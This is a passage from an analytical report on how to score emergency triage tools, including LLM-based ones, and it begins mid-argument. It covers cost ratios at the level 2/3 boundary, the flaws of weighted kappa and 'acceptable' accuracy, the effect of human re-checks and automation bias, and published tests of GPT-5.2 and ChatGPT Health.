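They tried this on four models of breast cancer risk, one of which they had tuned to a cut-off of 2%. On the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, the tuned model was the worst, at 0.042 compared with 0.026 for each of the others. On the bounded score, which covered only cut-offs from 1.66% to 3%, it was the best, at 0.00055 compared with 0.00066. A clinic that relied on the ordinary score would have rejected the model that best suited its decision. The example supports using a range of cut-offs, but only if someone with clinical knowledge restricts the range first.

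Van Calster and colleagues go further and criticise all measures that, like boundary sensitivity and specificity, sort patients into two groups without weighing the errors. They reviewed 32 measures and found that every one of this kind is improper at the cut-offs clinicians normally need. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Correcting the probabilities moved more women above the 10% cut-off, which raised sensitivity but lowered specificity and overall accuracy, even though the correction had improved the probabilities.

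*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) recommends reporting the AUROC (the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk than a random patient without it), a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition. An earlier version of the paper made the same four recommendations and treated sensitivity and specificity as optional.

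This advice suits a model that outputs probabilities, such as e-triage. It applies less well to a nurse or a language model that gives only a triage level, because there are no probabilities to calibrate or other cut-offs to try. An evaluator can still calculate net benefit at any cost ratio from the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. A boundary score such as sensitivity is therefore incomplete on its own, but readers can apply their own cost ratio if a study reports all three numbers.

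### How people have chosen the ratio

The usual method is to work out the ratio from the answer to a practical question. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking doctors how many patients they would biopsy to find one high-grade prostate cancer. If a urologist says ten, the cut-off is a 10% risk. The cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm is then 9, not 10, because one of the ten biopsies finds the cancer and the other nine are unnecessary.

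A urologist might justify a range of 5 to 20% for the risk at which to recommend a biopsy. The urologist thinks nobody should have one at a risk below 5%, partly because the biopsy itself carries a 4% risk of infection, and few patients would refuse one at a risk above 20%. In similar discussions about ADNEX, clinicians from several countries arrived at a range of 5 to 40% for recommending more extensive surgery. That corresponds to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5, a more than tenfold difference for the same operation.

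Sometimes the choice of cut-off within the range changes the decision. In an invented example from the 2016 paper, a new blood test would spare 25 of 75 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss 3 of 25 cancers. The cut-off has to be above about 11% for the test to be better than giving everyone a biopsy. So if two sensible urologists have cut-offs of 7% and 15%, the first should biopsy everyone and the second should use the test.

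Evidence about treatment can narrow the range. The 2019 guide gives the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients a side effect just as serious. The drug's benefit and harm are equal for a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, so that risk is the cut-off. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the cut-off would be 5%.

In triage, the equivalent of the drug's effect is the harm that a level 2 rating prevents by getting the patient seen sooner. The amount prevented varies by condition, and is probably large for a tear in the aorta and small for a heart attack in a hospital with a rapid ECG protocol. A single cost ratio for the 2/3 boundary is an average over all these conditions.

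An evaluator needs only a rough range for the ratio of the profit from a true alarm to the loss from a false one. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that both values are unknown in most applications, but a department that refuses to state a ratio still acts as if it had chosen one.

Neither ENA's handbook nor the triage studies by Sax, Hinson and Ivanov state how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. A researcher could ask triage nurses how many stable patients they would bring straight to a bed to avoid leaving one high-risk patient in the waiting room. Until someone does, we can only work out which ratios would justify what nurses already do. With the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence in the Californian records, nurses' decisions do better than flagging nobody only if a miss is at least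 8 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than flagging everyone only if it is less than about 80 times as bad. For e-triage, moving the 14,326 patients up from level 3 is worthwhile on average if a miss is at least 15 times as bad.

These figures suggest that a ratio of 1, which two-way accuracy implies, is far from what emergency departments do. But they don't show what anyone values, and they count every level 2 patient who turned out to be fine as a false alarm, even if the nurse was right to worry.

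### Who should choose it

A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy bears the harm of a needless procedure or a missed cancer, so his own preferences should count for a lot. Vickers and colleagues argue in the 2016 paper that researchers needn't consult every patient, because a range of cut-offs already allows for patients' differing preferences.

In triage, a miss and a false alarm can harm different people. A patient with chest pain would sensibly prefer to be assigned level 2 even if the risk is very small, because a false alarm mainly harms whoever waits longer as a result. A nurse can judge the risk to the patient at the desk but can't consult the people who will arrive in the next hour. Choosing how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm therefore means deciding how to divide a department's care among its patients. Someone accountable for all of them should make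 that decision, with advice from nurses and physicians about what each error does.

A developer that supplies a tool with the cut-offs already set may be the one who chooses the balance between misses and false alarms. Hospitals also have financial reasons to prefer some cut-offs to others. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues studied three departments that adopted their tool. Afterward, the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and more patients could use fast-track areas. Visits rose by more than 9%, and revenue rose by $15.4 million over 180 days. The number of patients in levels 1 and 2 was just over 22,700 both before and after.

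Those figures may reflect better triage, with the tool identifying patients who never needed to wait for a bed, or they may reflect cut-offs that are slightly too high. The economic study can't be used to tell which, because it counted visits, minutes and dollars but not missed high-risk patients. Publishing the cut-offs with their sensitivity and specificity would let a hospital check which explanation is right.

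## Scoring all five levels in order

A cost ratio weighs the two errors at one boundary, but the ESI has four boundaries, and a score at the 2/3 boundary leaves out errors that don't cross it. Researchers who want one number for the whole scale often report a weighted kappa or a loose form of accuracy that accepts some near misses, but both can make a dangerous tool look good.

Much of the trouble arises because the ESI is an *ordinal scale*, meaning its levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Level 2 is more urgent than level 3, and level 3 more urgent than level 4, but the two steps need not be the same size. The first depends on a judgement about danger, and the second on a prediction about tests and treatments. Scoring answers by how many levels apart they are requires assuming a size for each step.

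### Agreement beyond chance

Two nurses who picked levels at random would still agree on some patients. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented department from the first section, 50 of 200 patients belonged on the urgent side of the 2/3 boundary. The nurse put 55 patients there and placed 175 of the 200 on the correct side, so observed agreement is 87.5%. If the nurse had assigned the 55 urgent ratings at random, they would on average have correctly rated 25% × 27.5% of patients as urgent and 75% × 72.5% as less urgent. Chance agreement is therefore 61.25%, and kappa is (87.5 − 61.25)/(100 − 61.25), or 0.68.

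Kappa has a clear advantage over accuracy because it always gives a score of 0 to a rule that assigns everyone the same level. In Heerschap and colleagues' test on 10,030 hospital visits, assigning everyone level 2 beat both AI tools on "acceptable" accuracy, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa also depends on the mix of patients. If only 5% of the patients in the invented department were urgent, and the nurse's sensitivity and specificity stayed at 80% and 90%, kappa would fall from 0.68 to 0.39. In the 2010 doctoral thesis *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems*, Van der Wulp recommends plotting each kappa against the lowest and highest values it could have taken, so readers can see how skewed the data are.

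### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats a level 2 patient rated 3 and a level 2 patient rated 5 as equally wrong. Weighted kappa gives each error a penalty that depends on its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (total penalty / total penalty expected by chance)

With *linear* weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two answers. With *quadratic* weights, it is the square of that number, so errors of one, two and three levels have penalties of 1, 4 and 9. On a five-level scale, a one-level error gets 75% of full credit under linear weights and 94% under quadratic weights.

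Suppose two tools each triage the same 100 patients, of whom 20 belong in level 2, 40 in level 3, 20 in level 4 and 20 in level 5. Tool X puts ten of the level 2 patients in level 3. Tool Y puts five of the level 3 patients in level 5. Both tools place all the other patients correctly.

| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Boundary sensitivity | 50% | 100% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.86 | 0.93 |
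| Linear kappa | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.95 | 0.91 |

For the quadratic version, X's penalty is 10 × 1 = 10, compared with 190 expected by chance, so its kappa is 1 − 10/190 = 0.95. Y's penalty is 5 × 4 = 20, compared with 220 expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.91. Quadratic kappa therefore ranks X first, although X left half of the high-risk patients in the waiting room and Y left none. Y predicted no tests or treatments for five patients who needed at least two types. That error is a nuisance and occasionally worse, but it is hard to see why it should be penalized four times as heavily as overlooking someone who might collapse.

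Linear weights do better, but they dilute errors at the important 2/3 boundary. The number of levels between two answers is also the number of boundaries between them, so linear kappa is a weighted average of the kappas at the four boundaries. X has a kappa of 0.62 at the 2/3 boundary and 1 at the two below it, but its linear kappa is 0.91 because the 2/3 boundary gets only about a quarter of the weight. Each boundary's weight depends on how evenly it splits the patients, not on how dangerous errors there are. For a tool that assigned levels in the same proportions as the panel that graded the KATE gold set, the 1/2 boundary would get about 1% of the weight and the 2/3 boundary 31%. The 3/4 and 4/5 boundaries, which concern resources, would get 46% and 21%, or two thirds of the weight together.

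All these versions of kappa also ignore direction. Swapping the reference levels with the tool's levels turns every miss into a false alarm but doesn't change kappa. This is reasonable when a researcher compares two nurses, because neither is the standard, but it is a defect when one set of answers is the reference standard.

*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* shows that, on scales with an odd number of levels, the score can be completely insensitive to exact agreement on the middle level. On a five-level scale, this happens when one rater uses levels 1 and 5 equally often, and levels 2 and 4 equally often. A tool could then triage another thousand level 3 patients correctly without changing its score. Real departments rarely have such a symmetrical mix, but the flaw is still a concern because level 3 is usually the largest group.

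The case for quadratic weights is that bigger errors are worse. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool*, which compares two ways of triaging patients before they reach hospital, argues that rating a red (most urgent) patient yellow is less severe than rating that patient green. This is true, but it compares two errors on the same patient. It doesn't follow that rating a yellow patient green is as bad as rating a red patient yellow, which quadratic weights also assume.

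Large errors are also uncommon. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, a letter about a study of the Canadian triage scale, objects that weighted kappa gives little weight to one-level disagreements and a lot to extreme ones. Extreme disagreements are rare because few patients are at either end of the scale, so the score comes out too high. In Heerschap and colleagues' data, only about 100 of GPT-5.2's 4,266 errors were larger than one level, so quadratic weights would give nearly all of its errors the smallest possible penalty.

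### Weights for the severity of mistriage

Grafstein and colleagues (2003) warned that partial credit might inflate estimates of how reliable triage is. To address this, Van der Wulp and van Stel (2009), in *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, replaced the standard weights in weighted kappa with ones meant to reflect how serious each kind of mistriage is. They called the result triage-weighted kappa. Van der Wulp's thesis explains that the existing schemes "rewarded mistriage too extensively" and that the new weights substantially lowered the reported reliability of triage systems.

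*Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital* (2014) gives an idea of the size of the effect. Nurses who had just been trained in the ESI triaged written cases, and the researchers calculated four kappas from the same answers:

| Version | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.72 |
| Linear | 0.84 |
| Quadratic | 0.92 |
| Triage-weighted | 0.79 |

The linear and quadratic versions of kappa are above 0.80, which counts as "almost perfect" on a widely used scale, but the other two versions are not. Yet the nurses got 37.8% of the level 2 cases wrong, and 99.2% of those errors were under-triage, so they placed more than a third of the high-risk cases on the wrong side of the 2/3 boundary. The researchers concluded that the aggregate score had masked clinically significant errors.

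Triage-weighted kappa improves on the quadratic version, but a reader who saw only 0.79 still would not guess that more than a third of the level 2 cases were misses. Like the quadratic version, it gives partial credit, which makes it higher than the unweighted figure, and it averages over every level.

Readers often can't tell which version of weighted kappa a study used. Twomey (2011), in *Performance characteristics of the South African Triage Scale (Adult version)*, reviewed 26 studies of triage reliability and found that 19 did not report the type of weights. If the Belgian researchers had not reported theirs, their "weighted kappa" could have been anything from 0.79 to 0.92.

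### "Acceptable" accuracy in the SAFE-Triage study

Another way to use the order of the levels is to accept errors in the safer direction. Heerschap and colleagues did this in SAFE-Triage, a framework developed at Duke University for evaluating tools that patients would use before reaching a hospital. Their "acceptable" accuracy counts an answer as correct even if it is one level too urgent.

Unlike kappa, this measure distinguishes under-triage from over-triage. That distinction mattered in one of the study's side experiments, in which the researchers replaced each patient's own description of the complaint with a standard code from a primary care classification. GPT-5.2's exact accuracy rose from 57.5% to 60.1%, but its under-triage more than doubled, from 13.1% to 27.6%. Exact accuracy alone would have favored using the codes, while acceptable accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.9%, correctly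 indicating that they made triage worse.

However, the measure does not penalize a one-level false alarm at the 2/3 boundary. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) uses nearly the same measure, called "range accuracy". Of its 2,083 cases, 46% were level 2 and 45% were level 3, so assigning everyone to level 2 would score 91%. A tool's range accuracy means little unless it exceeds that figure.

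Neither exact nor acceptable accuracy separates the levels. Heerschap and colleagues' supplementary breakdown does:

| Reference level | Tool | Too urgent | Exact | One level too low | Two or more too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,185 patients) | GPT-5.2 | – | 32.9% | 65.2% | 1.9% |
| | Statistical model | – | 14.9% | 40.0% | 45.1% |
| 2 (4,872 patients) | GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 82.8% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
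| | Statistical model | 15.7% | 44.1% | 40.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 (3,930 patients) | GPT-5.2 | 65.6% | 34.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| | Statistical model | 49.3% | 50.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Both tools also gave too urgent a level to all 43 patients in levels 4 and 5.

The 1.9% and 45.1% are shares of the level 1 patients, not of each tool's errors. Triage nurses had judged that these patients needed a lifesaving intervention, but GPT-5.2 placed about 22 of them in level 3 or below, and the statistical model placed about 534 there. The statistical model under-triaged a little over twice as many patients as GPT-5.2 overall, but it made this most dangerous error about 24 times as often.

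The statistical model's design may be partly responsible, because the model treats an ordinal scale as a quantity. It estimates an *expected* ESI level from the patient's age, sex, medical history and main complaint, adjusts that number for particular symptoms, and rounds to the nearest level. If a patient seems equally likely to belong in level 1 or level 3, the expected level is 2, even though the patient almost certainly doesn't belong there. Averages also tend to fall near the middle of the scale, so the model will rarely assign level 1.

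For example, a nurse recorded level 1 for a woman in her twenties with a fever, headache and stiff neck. GPT-5.2 mentioned meningitis in all 20 runs but gave her level 2 every time. The statistical model put her in level 3, and its tool included a question about neck stiffness in only 2 of 20 runs.

Performance also varied with the complaint. Among 551 patients with acute neurological symptoms, 85% of whom belonged in level 1 or 2, GPT-5.2 under-triaged 26.3% and the statistical model 58.3%. This group includes stroke patients, so a hospital would want to know these rates before relying on either model's overall rate.

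The same breakdown gives approximate kappas of 0.24 unweighted and 0.38 with quadratic weights for GPT-5.2, and 0.05 and 0.11 for the statistical model. The statistical model therefore did barely better than assigning the same mix of levels at random. Kappa is more informative here than an acceptable accuracy of 67.2%. But all these scores measure agreement with the nurses' recorded levels, which may be wrong.

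The statistical model did give more consistent answers than GPT-5.2. When the researchers ran 40 written cases 20 times each, it gave each case the same level every time, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average. The statistical model would therefore have ranked higher in a study that measured only consistency, even though it missed 41% of the high-risk patients in the larger test.

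The 40 cases also tested how well the tools communicate. Two critical care clinicians rated GPT-5.2 higher on all 13 qualities they scored, including whether its advice was appropriate, but they knew which tool they were rating. The other tool's text was shorter and, by an automated measure, easier to read.

### Three ways to score the whole scale

**A score at each boundary.** An evaluator can calculate sensitivity and specificity at all four boundaries. For Heerschap and colleagues' tools, the first two are:

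| Boundary | GPT-5.2 sensitivity | GPT-5.2 specificity | Statistical model sensitivity | Statistical model specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33% | 95–96% | 15% | 88% |
| 2/3 | 91% | 34–35% | 59% | 50–51% |

There is a trade-off between the tools at the 2/3 boundary, but GPT-5.2 does better on both measures at the 1/2 boundary. It still recognises only a third of the level 1 patients. Comparing the tools at each boundary requires no weights and counts errors in opposite directions separately.

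This approach needs enough patients at every level. The study has only 43 patients in levels 4 and 5, too few to usefully measure specificity at the 3/4 boundary, and the KATE gold set has too few in level 1. Four boundaries also produce eight numbers, and a developer can advertise only the best of them.

A five-level scale allows 20 kinds of error, and an evaluator can list a separate penalty for each in a table and add up the total. A simpler version sets a penalty for each boundary crossed. If the penalty is 9 for a miss at the 2/3 boundary and 1 for every other crossing, Tool X's ten misses total 90 and Tool Y's five errors total 10, which reverses the ranking from quadratic kappa.

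*Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* comes close to this. Its version of kappa gives heavier penalties to disagreements of more than one level, and the heaviest to disagreements at the most urgent levels. But kappa divides the observed cost by the cost expected from chance. A department that wants to know how much harm its triage does has little use for that correction, because all the errors harm patients, not just those in excess of chance.

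A cost table is in principle the most complete of the three approaches, because it can account for an error's size, direction and position on the scale. But it requires 20 agreed costs, and agreement is unlikely soon, since the main triage studies state no cost ratio even for the 2/3 boundary. A total calculated from disputed costs also hides the dispute, and a reader who thinks one cost is wrong can't correct the total without knowing how many errors of each kind there were.

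The evaluator reports sensitivity and specificity at the boundary between levels 2 and 3, along with a five-by-five grid showing the number of patients at each combination of reference and assigned level. Readers can use the grid to calculate sensitivity and specificity at another boundary, a kappa, or a score that weights some errors more heavily than others.

A fuller display can also show where raters disagree. Twomey had 15 doctors and nurses triage 100 written cases on the four-level South African scale. Quadratic kappa was 0.76 for the doctors and 0.66 for the nurses, but graphs showed that ratings varied least for cases rated "emergency", "very urgent" or "routine" on average. Most of the inconsistency therefore concerned the "urgent" level, which is more useful for a trainer to know than the kappa value.

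This third approach is the best for most studies of the ESI. The grid shows errors that the headline figure leaves out, such as the roughly 770 level 1 patients whom GPT-5.2 placed in level 2. The evaluator should choose the headline boundary before seeing the results. A tool meant for a resuscitation area might need the 1/2 boundary instead, and one that sends patients to a fast-track clinic might need the 3/4 boundary.

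## What human re-checking changes

A score at the 2/3 boundary measures only the level that a nurse or an AI system gives a patient on arrival. Whether a miss harms the patient also depends on what happens afterwards. If an AI tool suggests level 3 for a patient with tearing chest pain and the nurse enters level 2 instead, the tool's dangerous error never reaches the patient. A *re-check* is a later human assessment that can correct the first classification. Its value depends on which patients the checker assesses and whether the checker already knows the first classification.

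### The checks around a triage level

In a department with an AI tool, the nurse can accept or override its suggestion. The nurse also checks the patient's vital signs against the ESI's limits before choosing a level. Staff may later reassess patients in the waiting room and change the level of anyone who gets worse.

The vital-signs step catches some misses. ENA cites an Iranian study of 551 patients whom staff moved up from level 3 to level 2, and 97.8% of them had a raised breathing or heart rate. But the study includes only patients whom the step caught, so it can't show what share of all misses the step catches. It would leave out, for example, a patient with a torn aorta and normal vital signs.

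ENA allows a nurse to change an assigned triage level only if the patient's condition changes before a physician or other provider has seen them, and only to a more urgent level. The nurse has to record what changed, why the level changed and what they did about it. Because nobody may move a patient from level 2 down to level 3, these changes can correct a miss without creating one.

Read literally, the handbook's rule provides no way to correct a triage level that was wrong from the start. Suppose a patient with chest pain is assigned level 3, and a second nurse thinks it should have been level 2. If the patient's condition hasn't changed since arrival, the nurse has no grounds for amending the level. Under the handbook, physicians also shouldn't assign a second level after a nurse has triaged the patient. A worried nurse would presumably fetch a doctor anyway, but the record would still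 show level 3. An evaluator working from records therefore needs the first level to score the nurse or the tool, and the amendments and treatment times to see how the department handled its errors.

A second opinion can also make triage worse. ENA describes pressure to downgrade patients in crowded departments. If a nurse gives in to it, a correct level 2 becomes a miss. ENA also warns against using the triage level to manipulate performance figures such as the time from arrival to an ECG.

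### How many misses remain

If a re-check only ever corrects misses, the number that remain is:

final misses = first misses × (1 − share caught)

KATE missed about 30 of the 150 high-risk patients in its gold set, so 30 is a realistic starting point for an example with hypothetical catch rates. If a nurse assesses every patient independently and catches 60% of the misses, 30 × 0.4 = 12 patients are still missed. A nurse who has already seen the tool's level 3 rating and is swayed by it might catch only 20%, leaving 24 missed.

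The formula needs another term if the checker can also downgrade patients whom the tool got right:

final misses = first misses × (1 − share caught) + first hits × share wrongly downgraded

| Re-check | Misses caught | Hits wrongly downgraded | Final misses | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30 | 80% |
| Independent | 60% | 0% | 12 | 92% |
| Swayed by the first label | 20% | 0% | 24 | 84% |
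| Independent, but under pressure to downgrade | 60% | 10% | 24 | 84% |

In the last row, the nurse still catches 18 of the tool's misses but downgrades 12 of the 120 patients it had correctly flagged. A careful re-check in a crowded department can therefore leave as many misses as a half-hearted one elsewhere.

A human checker will usually catch a smaller share of the classifier's misses than of all cases. Individual clinicians in the KATE study recognised about 77% of level 2 patients from the triage notes, but we shouldn't expect them to catch 77% of KATE's misses. The patients a classifier misses tend to be difficult, and a person reading the same notes will find many of them difficult too. A re-check at the bedside is more valuable than a second reading of the notes because a nurse who can see the patient has information the notes lack.

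A good re-check can matter more than a better classifier. If a tool misses 40 cases and human reviewers catch 60% of them, 16 remain, fewer than the 24 left by a tool with 30 misses and a 20% catch rate. But a developer who cites human review as a safeguard should have measured the catch rate, because assuming a high one makes the estimate of remaining misses low.

### Reviewing only the alarms

Reviewing every case takes time, so it is tempting to have people check only the alarms. KATE put 147 of the 729 gold-set patients in level 1 or 2, and about 27 of those were false alarms. Suppose a perfect reviewer examined all 147:

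| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 30 | 30 |
| False alarms | 27 | 0 |
| Boundary sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Boundary specificity | 95% | 100% |
| Two-way accuracy | 92% | 96% |

The reviewer corrects every false alarm but no misses, because the missed patients are among the 582 whom nobody looked at. Overall accuracy rises, but the high-risk patients in the waiting room are no better off. An imperfect reviewer would leave them worse off by dismissing some true alarms. The same problem arises when people review only the alarms from an AI safety classifier.

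A department that reviews only alarms also can't tell how many patients it misses. To estimate that, it has to examine a random sample of the patients who raised no alarm. In this example, about one in 19 of them is a miss, so a sample of 100 would contain around five. That gives a rough estimate of the miss rate, but checking the sample protects very few patients.

Checking patients whose predicted risk is just below the cut-off would find more misses for the same effort, provided the model's risk estimates are informative. Another approach is a safeguard that applies regardless of triage level, such as the Californian hospitals' rapid ECG for anyone who might be having a heart attack.

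### Tools that advise nurses

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) evaluated in clinical use the same tool that Levin and colleagues studied in 2026. Three emergency departments in one health system introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before its introduction at each with the 180 days after. Within seconds of receiving the triage data, the tool shows the nurse a recommended triage level and a plain-language explanation. The nurse can choose a different level.

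After the change, the share of patients in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. That is a modest gain for each patient, but it freed capacity across many visits.

Neither the shorter stays nor the fall in the share of patients in levels 1 and 2, from 27.3% to 24.9%, shows whether nurses missed fewer high-risk patients. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a reposted news account of the 2025 study, reports that nurses with the tool were more attentive to patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care. That is evidence against an increase in misses, but the study was not a randomised trial, and other changes during those two years may have caused some of the improvement.

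Comparing nurses by how often they agreed with the tool also doesn't show what their re-checking changed. According to Jikguard, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses with high agreement may simply have been better clinicians. More generally, a low override rate could mean that the tool is usually right or that nurses have stopped checking it. To distinguish these, an evaluator needs a reference triage level for each patient and separate counts of the overrides that corrected a miss and those that created one.

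*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that AI recommendations matched expert nurses' assessments in 76% to 92% of cases in Canadian and Australian studies. The other 8% to 24% were disagreements, but agreement rates don't show who was right or how often the two assessments fell on opposite sides of the decisive threshold. The review also describes a Chinese department where triage took 23% less time after the department introduced AI support.

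Adding human judgement to a model doesn't necessarily improve its predictions. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, nurses predicted at triage which patients the hospital would admit. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted and a machine-learning model identified 70.8%. Combining the two did no better than the model alone. This result may not apply at the 2/3 boundary. Many patients who need admission are in no immediate danger, and a nurse's impression of a patient's colour or breathing may help more in recognising danger than in predicting admission.

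#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough scrutiny. If a tool's label sways nurses in this way, their re-check is no longer independent, and they are less likely to catch the tool's misses. There is very little direct evidence about automation bias in triage.

The *Integrative Review* cites a pilot study at a Jordanian hospital in which nurses worried about automation bias, but their concerns don't show how often it occurs. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a survey conducted in 2025, covered nine emergency departments in Shanghai where nurses had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. It examined their intention to use such systems, not how often they caught wrong recommendations. The survey shows that departments already rely on nurses to supervise these tools.

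To measure the effect directly, researchers could give nurses cases with known answers, make the tool's suggestion wrong in some of them, and randomly vary whether the nurse sees the suggestion before or after recording a level. The experiment would also need a group with no tool, because nurses miss many level 2 cases on their own. Comparing the groups would give measured catch rates to replace the 60% and 20% assumed in the example.

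Until someone does this, there is a reasonable case for asking nurses to record their own level first and then showing them the tool's level only if it differs. That keeps the two judgements independent and limits the extra work to disagreements. But a nurse who has already recorded a level may be reluctant to change it, even when the tool is right.

### When the patient is the only check

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has no triage nurse to override it, and often no way to measure blood oxygen or blood pressure. The only re-check is the patient's own decision whether to follow the advice.

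Patients ignore some alarms. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* describes one study in which 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice they got. In another, 53% of the patients whom a tool triaged as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have sensibly ignored a false alarm, while others may have stayed home with a serious illness. Neither figure measures how often patients seek urgent care after a tool has wrongly told them they can wait.

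A randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people use medical advice from language models. The researchers gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever source they normally would.

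| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

In this study, people using a model did no better than the control group and clearly worse than the models alone, so the human step lost correct answers instead of catching wrong ones. Participants often left out details the model needed and sometimes did not follow a correct suggestion.

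The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary on both this study and a test of ChatGPT Health, Ranji argues that human clinicians are still better at real-world triage. That may be true, but neither study had a comparison group of clinicians triage the same cases, and emergency nurses also miss many high-risk patients.

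### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one with objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the prompt included an anchoring statement (such as someone playing down the symptoms), and whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care.

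Three physicians set the right answers using clinical guidelines. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer, and the results for those were:

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
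| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported finding was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This is the right kind of number to report, since the overall accuracy of 66% on these vignettes would have hidden it. But it is based on 64 responses to only four vignettes about two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

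Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in the version with test results, the carbon dioxide level suggested that breathing was beginning to fail. ChatGPT Health often noted the warning signs but then reassured the patient because they could still speak in full sentences. The other five misses were ketoacidosis cases, all from the version with laboratory results. The chatbot sent that patient to the emergency room every time when it was given only the symptoms.

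Most of the other serious cases couldn't test the emergency boundary. For 24 of the 60 vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and a possible mini-stroke, the physicians accepted either "go to the emergency room now" or "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". ChatGPT Health was right 99.5% of the time on these vignettes, but giving the less urgent answer every time would have scored 100%.

The 65% over-triage rate also comes from only four scenarios: a sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding from haemorrhoids. The rate was 95% when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, and 34% when it included objective findings. Advising someone with unexplained rectal bleeding to see a doctor is a mild false alarm. The chatbot recommended the emergency room in 35 of the 160 responses about patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so Healthcare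 Brew's (2026) report that it sent nobody without an emergency there can't be true of the whole test.

#### Could the chatbot tell when it needed checking?

A chatbot could refer uncertain cases to a nurse if its stated confidence were lower when it was wrong. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Even that small difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette, so stated confidence did not help identify which answers to re-check.

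Among the vignettes with two acceptable answers, adding an anchoring statement also raised the share of the chatbot's responses that shifted away from the baseline answer, from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard for suicide risk, a message that directs users to a crisis line. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when laboratory results were left out and in none when they were included. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author as saying the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support inconsistency more than inversion, since the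 message appeared in 17% of responses when the patient had identified a method and in 20% when they hadn't.

#### Objections from reviewers and OpenAI

The journal's reviewers raised several of these problems before publication. One pointed out that the 16 conditions barely changed the answers, so the 960 tests weren't really separate. Reviewers also objected that the prompts didn't resemble patients' messages and that the chatbot had to choose one of four letters.

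In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Combining these with the original emergencies would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses real emergencies, because each depends on how many easy and difficult cases the researchers included. The team also argued that real users would give less complete information, so the true error rate was probably higher.

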